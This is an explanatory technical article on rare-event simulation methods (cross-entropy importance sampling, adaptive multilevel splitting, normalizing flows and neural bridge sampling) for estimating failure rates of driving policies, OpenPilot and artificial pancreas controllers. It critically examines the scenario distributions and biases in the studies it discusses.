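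### How the search made driving dangerous

The distribution that the search found for the lidar policy places the surrounding cars so that they box in the tested car, raises the speed of the cars behind by 20%, and shifts the policy weights towards drivers who change lanes and brake hard more often. Much of the added danger thus comes from starting positions and speeds, the part of P0 that the researchers set by hand. If cars are boxed in more often in real traffic than under the researchers' Beta distributions, the true failure rate is higher than the estimate, and learning more from driver behaviour would not reveal by how much.

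Many of the dangerous runs were sideswipes, which O'Kelly and colleagues attribute to their choice to measure time-to-collision from the tested car's centre. If the tested car is 4.8 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a car that hits its front or rear is still 2.4 metres from the centre at impact, while one that hits its side is 0.9 metres away. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the time-to-collision at impact is 0.30 seconds for the end-on collision and 0.11 seconds for the sideswipe.

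With the threshold at 0.14 seconds, the sideswipe counts as a failure but the end-on collision does not. An end-on collision counts only if the closing speed is at least about 17 metres per second, or 38 miles per hour. All cars start at between 10 and 20 metres per second, so this happens only if one of them has nearly stopped or is still accelerating hard. The strictest estimate in the lidar table, about one dangerous run in 80,000, therefore leaves out most rear-end crashes, and the search was not directed towards them. Measuring the distance from the surface of the car would have removed this distortion, because every crash would then score zero.

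## Overnight insulin control: a generative model that produced unrealistic patients

Virtual patients are easier to check for realism than drivers drawn from the I-80 model. There are known limits on how a body can behave, but there is no simple test for whether a person would ever drive a certain way. *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applies the same framework to the artificial pancreas, an insulin pump guided by a glucose sensor. Many of the patients the researchers' first model produced were physically impossible. They describe the paper as preliminary work and do not name the controller they tested.

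### Why the night is dangerous

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin keeps their glucose high, which damages their organs, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low glucose level that can be fatal. In an artificial pancreas, a controller reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose that an insulin pump delivers.

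The controller can only lower glucose. If it gives too much insulin, it can stop the pump, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working, and a sleeping patient cannot eat to raise their glucose. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore simulated the last meal of the evening and the fast that follows.

The safety score f is the lowest blood glucose during the fast, and the threshold γ is 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the clinical definition of hypoglycaemia. This score is more direct than time-to-collision, because low glucose is itself the harm. But 70 is a cautious limit. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) puts severe hypoglycaemia at 54, and the American Diabetes Association recommends a limit of 4% of the time below 70, almost an hour a day. A night that counts as a failure here may therefore be medically acceptable.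 The score also ignores duration, so five minutes at 69 and three hours at 45 count equally as failures.

The researchers simulated the patient's body with the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator, built at the universities of Virginia and Padua. Its differential equations model how glucose moves through the blood and tissues, insulin from the skin to the blood, and food through the stomach and gut. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers, and three months later cleared a human trial on simulation evidence alone. The paper also warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people.

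The researchers ran the simulator 72,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a twelve-hour night takes 0.6 seconds to simulate, and 100,000 nights, or 274 years' worth, take about 17 hours.

### Meals with a maximum size

The base distribution P0 covers what the patient eats and how their body works. For eating, O'Kelly and colleagues used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which samples the whole US population. The survey does not separate type 1 from type 2 diabetes, so they selected people who were diagnosed before the age of 40, began insulin within a year and still used it. They took the length of the overnight fast and the carbohydrate in the last meal before it from two days of food records, which they treated as consecutive.

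They counted anything with at least one calorie as a meal. If someone eats a large dinner at seven and a biscuit at ten, the scenario includes the biscuit but omits the dinner and any dinner insulin still active at bedtime.

They then fitted a logit-normal distribution to the two numbers. It takes a normally distributed variable Z and squeezes it into an interval from a to b:

Y = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−Z)).

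However extreme Z is, Y stays between a and b, which the researchers set to the smallest and largest values in the survey sample. (Their formulas break down at these two values, which correspond to Z = −∞ and Z = +∞, so they must have widened the interval slightly or dropped the extremes, though they do not mention it.) They chose a bounded distribution to avoid unrealistic values. A normal distribution would give some meals a negative amount of carbohydrate, and a long-tailed one would occasionally produce a meal with a kilogram of sugar.

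However, the bound also rules out rare meals that people do eat. In a sample of 199 people, the chance that the next person eats more than all of them is one in 200, but P0 gives such a meal probability zero. If the true failure probability is one in 1,000 and large meals cause most failures, the evenings P0 excludes could account for most of the risk. Neither importance sampling nor more runs can include them in the estimate.

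### A million synthetic patients

The simulator comes with thirty virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. O'Kelly and colleagues used an implementation that describes each patient with 61 parameters. To generate an unlimited number of patients, they fitted a 61-dimensional logit-normal distribution to each group of ten. Ten patients are too few to estimate reliably how 61 parameters vary together, so they used the graphical lasso, as in the highway study.

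They drew 1,000,000 synthetic patients from this model. Roughly 40% quickly became dangerously hypoglycaemic without taking any insulin or eating anything.

A person with type 1 diabetes who stops taking insulin has the opposite problem of rising glucose. For a later version of the simulator, the developers accept a virtual patient only if glucose settles above 300 mg/dL without insulin. O'Kelly and colleagues concluded that their distribution was unrealistic, at least for this simulator, and that dependencies between the parameters were essential.

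The simulator's equations suggest how this can happen. In a resting patient, the liver must release glucose as fast as the brain and other tissues use it. Different parameters set these two rates, so their values have to be consistent with each other. A generative model with the wrong correlations can combine one patient's low release with another's high use, and glucose then starts to fall whatever the controller does. Bounding each parameter separately doesn't prevent this, because every value can lie well within its observed range. Kovatchev and colleagues count only 26 free parameters in the simulator's model, which suggests that many of the 61 follow from the others, but the graphical lasso sets most direct links between parameters to zero.

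If the researchers had used this model, the estimated failure probability would have been about 40% or more for any controller, and they would have noticed the problem. A defect affecting one patient in 1,000 would be more dangerous, because the resulting failure rate would be believable. The search would also make such a defect more prominent, because it looks for the easiest failures.

O'Kelly and colleagues tried to repair the model by restricting it to the convex hull of the realistic 60%, the set of all weighted averages of those patients. The attempt failed, which they attribute to the number of dimensions. In one dimension, the hull is the interval between the lowest and highest values, and nearly every new draw falls inside it, but in 61 dimensions almost none do. If the parameters were independent standard normal variables, a typical new patient would lie about 7.8 units from the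 centre, while the most extreme of 600,000 others would reach only about 5 units in that patient's direction. The hull would therefore exclude nearly every new patient, realistic or not.

It would have been simpler to test each synthetic patient without insulin and discard those whose glucose fell. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, adopted this kind of filter for the 2013 version. They acknowledge that the 2008 patients were drawn at random and that some could be physiologically implausible. Besides the 300 mg/dL rule, they limit how much carbohydrate one unit of insulin may cover, and they reject patients whose parameters are beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average, allowing for correlations. Like the bound on meals, this last rule removes unusual patients who may be realistic and at high risk. Patients who pass these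 tests may also still be unrealistic in other respects.

### From a population to one person

O'Kelly and colleagues stopped modelling the population and allowed only small variations around the known patients. For each parameter, they centred an interval on the patient's value and made it a tenth as wide as the range across the patient's age group. If a parameter ranges from 50 to 110 among the ten adults, a patient with a value of 80 has an interval from 77 to 83, and about 99% of draws lie between 78.2 and 81.8. All 61 parameters vary independently, because the researchers had no information about how small changes within one person are correlated.

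This keeps every synthetic patient close to one that works in the simulator. Ignoring dependencies caused the earlier trouble, and the independent variation still ignores them, although the mismatches should now be much smaller. The researchers do not report repeating the test without insulin or food.

The researchers justify the choice by saying that each of the thirty patients is known to be realistic. That is too strong if the thirty were generated like the simulator's full set of 300. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, the developers drew the 2008 simulator's patients from distributions whose spread came from adults without diabetes. If the thirty were drawn this way too, the researchers fitted their generative model to ten draws from an older one and lost most of the older model's correlations.

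The narrower model also estimates how often a controller fails for one patient, whereas the population model would have estimated how often it fails across everyone with type 1 diabetes, which is what a regulator needs to know. The single-patient estimate is useful to someone choosing settings for a particular person, or to the more than 1,000 patients who, by 2018, had modified their devices with unregulated open-source software. But using the model for a real person would require estimating 61 parameters, many of which nobody can observe directly.

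O'Kelly and colleagues tested three patients, one from each age group, which is too few to estimate the failure rate across a population. Suppose the controller fails on 10% of nights for one patient in 100 and on one night in 100,000 for everyone else. The population rate is then about one night in 1,000, and nearly all the failures occur in the vulnerable 1%. A random sample of 30 patients would include none of these vulnerable patients about 74% of the time.

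The new question is still only partly personal, because the meals come from the national survey. The estimate describes someone with one patient's body who eats like a different survey respondent every night. A patient's actual risk may be much lower than the estimate if their habits are regular, or higher if they often eat late and heavily.

### More failures per run, mostly from over-eating

For each of the three patients, the researchers ran the cross-entropy search in rounds of 1,000 simulations and then drew 100,000 scenarios from the resulting distribution. These scenarios produced 2 to 10 times as many hypoglycaemic nights as naive Monte Carlo, and the estimates had 2 to 4 times less variance. The child had the rarest failures and the largest relative gain. According to the abstract, the method needs about an order of magnitude fewer simulations, but a variance 2 to 4 times lower reduces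 the number needed only by a factor of 2 to 4, before counting the simulations used in the search.

The gain for the child is hard to reconcile with the published settings. On the scale of Z, the search could move the mean of the distribution by at most 0.1 for the child and the adolescent and 0.5 for the adult. Each physiological parameter has a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale, so the child's mean could move by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. Such a shift can at most roughly double the frequency of an event that happens once in 10,000 runs, and the variance of a rare-event estimate cannot fall by a larger factor than the event's frequency rises. A bigger gain would be possible only if the meal and fasting variables varied much less than the physiology, which seems unlikely.

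O'Kelly and colleagues observed that the search concentrated on over-eating, plausibly because a large meal leads to a large dose of insulin, which keeps acting after the body has absorbed the food. But the way they built P0 probably contributed too, because meals vary as much as they do across the country, while each physiological parameter stays within a few per cent of its group's range. If a patient's insulin sensitivity could change as much as it does after a marathon, an example the researchers give, the search might have concentrated on those changes instead.

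Over-eating also pushes the search towards the upper bound on meal size, where P0 is least reliable. And because the search only moves the centre of a single distribution, it can miss other causes of failure. For example, a glucose sensor that reads too high can cause an overdose, but the search cannot make this more common because the sensor's random errors, though simulated, are not among the 63 numbers it can adjust.

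The simulator adds its own error. *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in real trials of closed-loop systems than among the 2008 version's virtual patients. The 2013 revision made insulin act more strongly as glucose falls. It also lowered the average resting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dL, reducing the margin above the failure threshold from 70 to 50 mg/dL. Both changes make low glucose more likely, so using the older version probably biased the 2018 study's failure rates downward.

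One omission has the opposite effect. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) added the rise in glucose that many patients have during the night. Without it, simulated glucose may be too low towards morning. The trial data suggest that the overall error is still an underestimate, but they cover meals by day as well as by night.

### Patient simulators in 2025 and 2026

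Researchers still test most new controllers on a handful of virtual patients. *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) tested its controller on ten adults for five days and gave it the exact size of every meal. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) used ten adults and ten adolescents, and justifies the number by claiming that they represent everyone with the disease. Even if those twenty were a random sample and the controller failed none of them, we could only be 95% confident that it would fail at most 14% of patients.

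In *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery*, Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri (2026) used a larger group, 100 virtual adults, to test a controller that adjusts to its user from day to day. Time in the target glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL improved by 4% after 17 weeks. They note that developers tune most current controllers for the whole population, which can make them too cautious for some individuals.

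Kwon and colleagues trained controllers with eight learning algorithms designed to respect safety limits, then tested whether the controllers stayed safe on new simulated patients. Controllers that kept within the limits on their training patients often violated those limits on new patients. Adding a separate program that predicts glucose and discourages dangerous doses restored much of the lost safety. A low failure probability for one simulated patient is therefore weak evidence of a low failure probability for another, even within the same family of simulators.

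Another approach is to compare two versions of a controller instead of estimating an absolute risk. Screven, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, after translating the dosing software of Trio, an open-source insulin system, into another programming language. They ran the old and new versions on all thirty virtual patients with identical meals. Both versions kept glucose in the target range 84.9% of the time, and at least 99% of paired glucose values differed too little to matter clinically.

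The default settings were too aggressive for several virtual patients, so the researchers first tuned the settings for each patient to keep blood glucose below 70 mg/dL less than 4% of the time. Two children, aged 9 and 10, never met this target. The simulated meals also stayed within about 10% of a standard size, so the test could not include the over-eating that dominated the 2018 results.

Screven and colleagues supplemented these tests with recordings from real users. They subtracted the estimated effect of insulin from each recorded change in glucose, leaving the combined effect of food, exercise, stress and sensor noise. They then tested both versions of the software against this same disturbance. The method needs no synthetic patients, and any error in the estimated insulin effect applies equally to both versions. It does not predict actual glucose levels, so it can show that an update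 changes little but cannot give the probability of a dangerous night.

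## OpenPilot: a failure rate for a commercial driver-assistance system

OpenPilot is a commercial product, unlike the research code that drove on the simulated I-80. Comma AI sells a dashboard device that runs the software, which steers and controls speed on highways while the driver watches the road. By 2019, more than 4,500 cars had it, and it had covered over ten million miles. Norden and colleagues tested it that year with the risk-based framework, in what they call the first independent evaluation of a commercially available driving system.

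The three researchers had no affiliation with Comma AI, but all worked at Trustworthy AI, a company built on this kind of testing. According to The Org's career profile *Aman Sinha*, Sinha co-founded the company, which launched a risk-modelling service called TrustworthySearch and was acquired by Waymo in 2021. The researchers had nothing obvious to gain from a good or bad result for OpenPilot, but they had a commercial reason to show that their method was efficient.

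### Moving OpenPilot into a simulator

On the road, OpenPilot's neural networks use camera images to estimate the car's motion and the positions of lanes and other vehicles. A planner then uses model-predictive control, repeatedly computing the best path for the next few seconds and following only the beginning of it. A simpler controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

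The researchers wrote a modified version, TestPilot, which feeds the same networks images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In a real car, the components run in parallel and exchange messages when they are ready. TestPilot runs the control components one after another on the simulator's clock, so rerunning a scenario reproduces any failure. This may also hide failures that depend on a message arriving late.

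Each scenario puts the tested car and five others on a one-kilometre stretch of highway with a bend, for up to ten seconds. A scenario is defined by 426 numbers. Of these, 404 set how the other drivers behave, under the same driver model as in the I-80 study, and 18 set the starting positions and speeds. The last four set the weather, which the I-80 study did not vary. The researchers chose the distributions for the starting conditions by hand, as they had in the I-80 study, and also hand-picked those for the weather.

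The safety score is still the smallest time-to-collision in the run, but it is now measured between the rectangles that enclose the two cars instead of from the tested car's centre. This removes the bias towards sideswipes. A run fails if its score is below 0.1 seconds, which still includes some near misses. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, for example, a gap of just under half a metre counts as a failure.

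### Adaptive multilevel splitting

OpenPilot turned out to fail about once in 10,000 runs. The researchers began each search with 450 scenarios, which at that rate contain 0.045 failures on average. Adaptive multilevel splitting finds failures from such a start by moving through scenarios that are progressively more dangerous. It rests on writing the small probability as a product of larger ones:

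P0(f(X) < γ) = P0(f < L₁) × P0(f < L₂ | f < L₁) × … × P0(f < γ | f < L₍K−1₎).

The levels L₁, L₂ and so on are thresholds that fall towards γ, and each factor is the chance that a run already below one level is also below the next. If the levels are close together, every factor is large, and a few hundred runs can estimate it. The method chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N scenarios from P0 and run them.
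2. Sort the runs by score and discard the safest fraction δ. The score at the cut is the new level L, and the share of runs below it is the next factor in the product.
3. Replace each discarded scenario with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
4. Alter each copy by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Propose a small random change and run the new scenario. If its score is not below L, keep the old version. Otherwise accept the change, always if the new scenario is at least as likely under P0 and with probability P0(new)/P0(old) if it is less likely. Do this T times.
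5. Return to step 2 until the level reaches γ, then multiply the factors.

(Step 4 describes the simplest version, with changes that are equally likely in either direction.)

Suppose ten runs have minimum times-to-collision of 9.0, 7.5, 6.0, 5.2, 4.8, 4.1, 3.6, 2.9, 2.2 and 1.5 seconds, and δ is one half. The method discards the five safest runs and sets the level to 4.8 seconds, and the first factor is 0.5. One of the replacements might be a copy of the 3.6-second run. If slightly lowering the starting speed of the car ahead changes the copy's score to 3.1, the method can keep the change. If the score rises to 5.0, which is above the level, the method undoes the change. After enough such moves, the ten scenarios are again a sample of ordinary traffic, restricted to runs below 4.8 seconds, and the method can discard the five safest again.

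Each full level discards a fraction δ of the runs and multiplies the probability by 1 − δ, so reaching p takes ln p / ln(1 − δ) levels, rounded up because the last level is partial. For p = 10⁻⁴, the method goes through 88 levels if each full level discards 10% of the runs and 14 if it discards half.

We can approximate the relative variance of the overall estimate by adding the relative variances of its factors. A factor P estimated from N independent runs has a relative variance of (1 − P)/(PN). For the table, we assume 450 scenarios, ten moves for every replaced scenario, and moves that mix the population perfectly.

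| | Discard 10% | Discard half |
|---|---|---|
| Levels needed for p = 10⁻⁴ | 88 | 14 |
| Scenarios replaced at each level | 45 | 225 |
| Simulations in total | 40,000 | 32,000 |
| Relative error of the estimate | 15% | 17% |
| Relative error of naive Monte Carlo with as many simulations | 50% | 56% |

Discarding half gives a slightly worse estimate but lets 225 simulations run in parallel instead of 45. In both columns, splitting has about one-eleventh the variance of naive Monte Carlo.

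Splitting's advantage over naive Monte Carlo grows as failures get rarer, because its relative variance increases with log(1/p), while that of naive Monte Carlo increases with 1/p. If OpenPilot became ten times safer, splitting would need a quarter more levels and a quarter more scenarios per level for the same relative precision. This is about 56% more runs, while naive Monte Carlo would need ten times as many.

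Unlike the cross-entropy search on the simulated I-80, splitting does not assume a particular shape for the distribution of failures. It also needs no likelihood ratios, so its search does not have to stay close to P0.

The search method can reliably find only failures that it can approach gradually. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples and the mixing of the Markov chain limit which kinds of failure it discovers. Suppose half of OpenPilot's failures happen abruptly, in scenarios whose close neighbours all have high scores. The early levels discard those neighbours, so a search will find the abrupt failures only if one of them is among its first 450 scenarios, which happens about 2% of the time. There is an 85% chance that seven independent searches would all miss them. The seven estimates would then agree, but at half the true failure probability.

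This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee that splitting is unbiased. The rare search that starts with an abrupt failure gives an estimate that is far too high, which makes the average over very many searches correct. A tester who runs seven searches will probably never see such an estimate.

### Training a sampler on the failures

Splitting ends with a collection of failing scenarios but provides no efficient way to draw more. Norden and colleagues therefore trained a normalizing flow on the collection. A normalizing flow is a generative model that transforms normally distributed noise, z, into a scenario, x = g(z), through an invertible function.

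Because g is invertible, the density of any scenario can be calculated exactly: it is the density of the noise that produced it, divided by the factor by which g stretches space at that point. In one dimension, take x = 3 + 2z. The scenario x = 5 comes from z = 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. The function stretches every interval to twice its length, so the density at x = 5 is 0.121. In many dimensions, the stretching factor is the absolute determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of g:

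log ρ(x) = log φ(z) − log |det J(z)|,

where φ is the density of the noise and ρ that of the scenarios.

A flow chains several such functions, each with adjustable weights, and the logarithm of its overall stretching factor is the sum of the logarithms of the individual factors. A general 426 × 426 determinant is slow to compute, so designers use functions with a triangular Jacobian, whose determinant is the product of the 426 numbers on its diagonal. Training adjusts the weights to make the failures already found as likely as possible, by maximising the sum of log ρ(x) over them.

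The trained flow can generate new scenarios that resemble the failures, so it serves as the sampling distribution Q for ordinary importance sampling. Each failing run x has weight P0(x)/ρ(x). Computing this weight requires the flow's density ρ, so a model that could only generate scenarios would not be enough.

However, the flow brings back the likelihood ratios that splitting avoids, in 426 dimensions. Suppose it learns the failures perfectly except for the means of the 404 driver weights, which it has to estimate from 450 independent examples. Each mean will be off by about 1/√450, or 0.047 standard deviations. By the formula from the I-80 study, the resulting spread in the likelihood ratios multiplies the number of draws needed by exp(404/450), or about 2.5. If many of the 450 are near-copies, and the set carries only as much information as 100 independent failures, the factor is exp(404/100),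 or about 57. How well the flow works therefore depends on how thoroughly the Markov chain has separated the copies.

### How much the method saved

The researchers ran splitting seven times and ran naive Monte Carlo with the same number of simulations. They also made about 160,000 naive runs as a reference. Altogether they simulated roughly 40,000 miles, or about 320,000 runs of 200 metres each.

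Naive Monte Carlo was more efficient for thresholds above 0.8 seconds, where more than one run in 1,000 counts as a failure. Below that, splitting was more efficient, and at 0.1 seconds it reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten. That factor is close to the theoretical value in the table, although the agreement depends on the assumption of ten moves.

The flow did much better. At a threshold of 0.1 seconds, it produced about 1,000 times as many failures as naive Monte Carlo, and for thresholds up to one second its estimates had about 100 times less variance. Unequal likelihood ratios thus reduced the gain by roughly a factor of ten. This comparison is fairer than the one on the simulated I-80 because Norden and colleagues gave naive Monte Carlo as many simulations as the search and the flow used combined.

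The estimated failure rate is about one in 10,000 runs. At that rate, the 160,000 reference runs would contain only about 16 failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval from one in 17,500 to one in 6,200. This is precise enough to rule out a gross error, but not to test the flow's accuracy. With 40,000 simulations, a hundredfold reduction in variance would give a relative error of 5%, compared with 25% for the reference. If the flow missed a fifth of the failures, comparison with the reference would probably not reveal it.

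### One failure in 1,250 miles

Norden and colleagues converted their result into a distance. The cars travel at about 20 metres per second and each run lasts ten seconds, so a run covers about 200 metres. Ten thousand runs cover about 2,000 kilometres, so one failure in ten thousand runs is roughly one failure in 1,250 miles.

*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives Tesla's unaudited figure for the average American driver, one major collision per 660,164 miles. This is close to the RAND benchmark of one reported crash per 526,000 miles or so. At face value, the simulated OpenPilot got into serious danger 400 to 500 times as often as people crash.

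The figure of one failure in 1,250 miles estimates how often OpenPilot would get into danger if nobody intervened. The most important difference between the simulation and real driving is that real cars have a driver. OpenPilot requires constant supervision, and its driver-monitoring system disengages it if the driver looks away, but the simulation includes neither the driver nor the monitoring. The figure cannot be a crash rate for real OpenPilot cars, because the ten million miles driven by 2019 would then have included 8,000 crashes or extremely close calls, yet Norden and colleagues remark on the lack of publicly discussed incidents.

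Most OpenPilot cars also have radar to help detect vehicles ahead. CARLA had no radar model at the time, so the simulated car relied on its camera alone. The researchers acknowledge that radar might have prevented some of the crashes.

The starting conditions also affect the failure rate. Six cars spread over up to 500 metres of highway is light traffic on average, but each car's position is drawn independently. If we take the published distributions as they stand, at least one other car starts within 10 metres of the tested car, measured along the road between their centres, in about one run in five. If that car is in the same lane, OpenPilot begins with a gap of about 5 metres at 45 miles per hour, a situation it might never have got into by itself. Since a run lasts only ten seconds, these close starts make up a larger share of the simulated driving than they would of a long trip. Starting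 each run earlier, so that the cars could settle into ordinary gaps, would add more miles for each such emergency.

The only real-world figures the researchers could find for comparison were disengagement rates, which measure how often a human takes over from the software. In 2018, Comma AI claimed one disengagement per hour, which at the simulated speed of 45 miles per hour is about 28 times the simulated failure rate. Waymo reported one disengagement in 11,000 miles, Cruise one in 5,200, Zoox one in 1,900 and Nuro one in 1,000. Norden and colleagues warn that no standard defines when a disengagement should occur. A driver may take over out of caution long before any danger, or may do so late, so these rates can neither confirm nor refute the simulated failure rate.

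The estimate is more useful for comparing versions of OpenPilot than for working out the number of miles between failures. If a new version fails once in 20,000 runs under the same conditions, its failure rate in that traffic is half that of the old version.

### Four kinds of failure

To see what the failures had in common, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They reduced each failing scenario from 426 numbers to two. The first mainly reflects the weather, and the second mainly reflects the difference in speed between the cars. The failures formed four clusters:

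| | Small difference in speed | Large difference in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | glancing collisions | violent collisions |
| Rain | glancing collisions | violent collisions |

OpenPilot's vision networks could lose track of the car ahead in bright sun and misjudge the lane boundaries in heavy rain. A typical rain failure was twice as likely under P0 as a typical sun failure, which suggests developers should work on the rain failures first.

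That ranking depends on the weather the researchers chose. Cloudiness, in CARLA's units, lies between 0 and 30 in half of the scenarios and between 60 and 100 in the other half. It rains whenever cloudiness is 70 or more, at an intensity equal to the cloudiness, so it rains in 42% of runs, and never lightly. If it rained in 5% of runs instead and everything else stayed the same, each rainy scenario would become 8.4 times less likely and each dry one 1.6 times more likely. A typical sun failure would then be about seven times as likely as a typical rain failure.

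The same choice helps to explain why the weather clusters look so distinct. P0 contains no scenarios with cloudiness between 30 and 60, so failures would form a sunny group and a cloudy group even if OpenPilot were equally unreliable in all weather. The frequency of glare is also uncertain. The sun's height varies from 0 to 90 degrees, but its compass direction, which determines whether a car on a given stretch of road drives into the sun, does not vary. The rain and glare are also computer graphics, and the networks were built for real camera images, so a network may fail in CARLA's rain either because of the rain itself or because it looks artificial.

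The researchers used OpenPilot's debug output to examine one of the glare crashes in detail. At first the vision system located the car ahead with little uncertainty. Then the sun blinded the camera. The vision system's estimate of the car's position moved well forward, and its reported uncertainty became large, as it should have. But the planner gave too little weight to the uncertainty and planned a path that was safe only if the estimate was right. The vehicle accelerated and hit the car ahead.

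Separate tests of the vision system and the planner might have missed this failure, which appeared only when the two ran together. The vision network correctly signaled that it could no longer locate the car, and the planner's path was safe for the position it received. The researchers recommend improving the vision system's performance in bad weather and making the planner more cautious when uncertainty is high.

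The search needed only one number per run to find this crash, but explaining the crash required access to the software. Even with that access, the explanation took some work. In a shorter version of the paper, presented at a workshop in 2019, Norden and colleagues identified the vision system as the main cause and did not include the analysis of the planner. An outside tester of closed software would see the crash but not the debug output, and might well stop at the same diagnosis.

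### OpenPilot since 2019

Comma AI has since replaced most of the software that the researchers tested. In 2021 it began to use models trained end to end, which learn to drive directly from images without relying on lane lines or other hand-coded features. According to the company's release notes for *openpilot 0.10*, from 2025, a learned model has replaced model-predictive control for all steering. The same change applies to speed control only in Experimental mode. In Chill mode, speed control still relied on a conventional program for following the car ahead. The 2019 failure also concerned following the car ahead, but the results are not a reliable guide to how often either mode would fail today.

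The same release improved the detection of stopped cars, and Comma AI checked this with 25 CARLA scenarios in which the car approaches a stationary vehicle at various speeds. Such a test can show that an update helped in the chosen situations, but it cannot give a failure rate because the scenarios are not a random sample of ordinary driving. Even with a random sample, passing all 25 would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 11%.

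Comma AI also uses generative models for training. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two training simulators. One produces new views by reprojecting recorded video. The other is a world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's actions. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the release that followed, the company trained its newest driving model entirely inside a world model. That world model had learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video, compared with 45 minutes of traffic recordings for the I-80 driver model.

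One reason Comma AI gives for the change is that the driving model learned to exploit flaws in the older simulators' images. A system trained this way could perform better in its own simulator than on the road, so a failure rate measured in that simulator would be too low. Comma AI predicts that a large enough world model will prevent this. A separate simulator such as CARLA gives a more independent test, but its images are less realistic.

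In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into OpenPilot and an estimated 30,000 Comma devices. The investigation covers five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane, two of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). NHTSA's early review suggests that OpenPilot may not have adequately detected or responded to these vehicles. The agency has not yet verified whether the system was active in every crash, which is one of the investigation's stated aims (TechRadar, *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*).

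The 2019 study was poorly suited to finding crashes of this kind. Every simulated car started at 15 metres per second or more, so OpenPilot could meet a stationary vehicle only if another driver braked to a halt within the ten-second run. A car or emergency vehicle already stopped in the lane has probability zero under P0, and neither splitting nor the flow can generate that scenario.

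## Rocket landing, car racing and runway detection: estimating risk when the scenario distribution is given

In the driving and insulin studies, an error in the failure rate could come from the estimator or the scenario distribution, and it was usually impossible to tell which. Two later groups took the scenario distribution, P0, as given. They wrote it down themselves or copied it from a computer game, where a program actually generates the scenarios. For most of their test systems, they could also find the true failure probability, exactly or with millions of naive runs, and so measure an estimator's error.

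*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) tested a new estimator, neural bridge sampling, this way on a toy formula, a car in a valley, two rockets and two racing programs. Like the multilevel splitting used on OpenPilot, it moves a population of scenarios towards failure in stages, but it defines the stages, moves the scenarios and calculates the final probability differently.

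### Tilting the distribution towards failure

Splitting discards every run above the current level, however close it came. Neural bridge sampling replaces this hard cut-off with a gradual penalty. At stage k, it works with the tilted density

ρₖ(x) = P0(x) · exp(−βₖ · max(f(x) − γ, 0)).

A failing scenario keeps its full density under P0, while a safe one loses density according to how far its score lies above the threshold. βₖ sets the strength of this penalty. With β₀ = 0 there is no penalty, so ρ₀ is P0. As β grows, safe scenarios lose more density until only failures remain.

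The total of ρₖ over all scenarios is called its normalizing constant, Zₖ. It starts at 1 and falls towards pγ as the penalty grows. As in splitting, the failure probability is then a product of manageable factors, here the ratios of these constants and one final fraction:

pγ = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × P_K(f(X) ≤ γ),

where P_K is the last tilted distribution.

Suppose five simulated rockets land 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 metres from the centre of a landing pad, and a landing 15 metres or more from the centre counts as a failure. All five are safe by margins of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres. Sinha and colleagues raise β until the average penalty factor falls to 0.3. In this example, the average reaches 0.3 at β = 0.47, where the five factors are 0.09, 0.15, 0.24, 0.39 and 0.62. Choosing β requires no new simulations because the scores are already known.

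A full run of the method goes as follows.

1. Draw N scenarios from P0 and simulate them. Sinha and colleagues used N = 1,000.
2. Raise β until the average factor is 0.3, or by less if that would overshoot the failure region.
3. Draw a new population from the old one, with each scenario's chance of selection proportional to its factor. In the example, the 14-metre landing has a 42% chance of filling each place and the 10-metre landing 6%.
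4. Move every copy through T rounds of Markov chain Monte Carlo, so that the copies spread out. The researchers used T = 8.
5. Train a normalizing flow on the moved scenarios.
6. Estimate the ratio of the new normalizing constant to the old one.
7. Go back to step 2 until a set share of the population fails, then multiply the ratios and that share.

### Moving along the gradient

In step 4, splitting would propose a random change and check whether the scenario was still dangerous enough. Neural bridge sampling also uses the gradient of the safety score, which gives the direction in which the score falls fastest.

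It does this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses mechanics to propose new scenarios. The method treats the scenario as the position of a ball on a landscape that is lower where ρₖ is higher. At each move, it gives the ball a random push and calculates where the ball rolls. One force pulls the ball back towards scenarios that are common under P0, and another, proportional to β, pushes it towards lower safety scores. The method then accepts or rejects the new position to correct for the error of calculating the path in steps.

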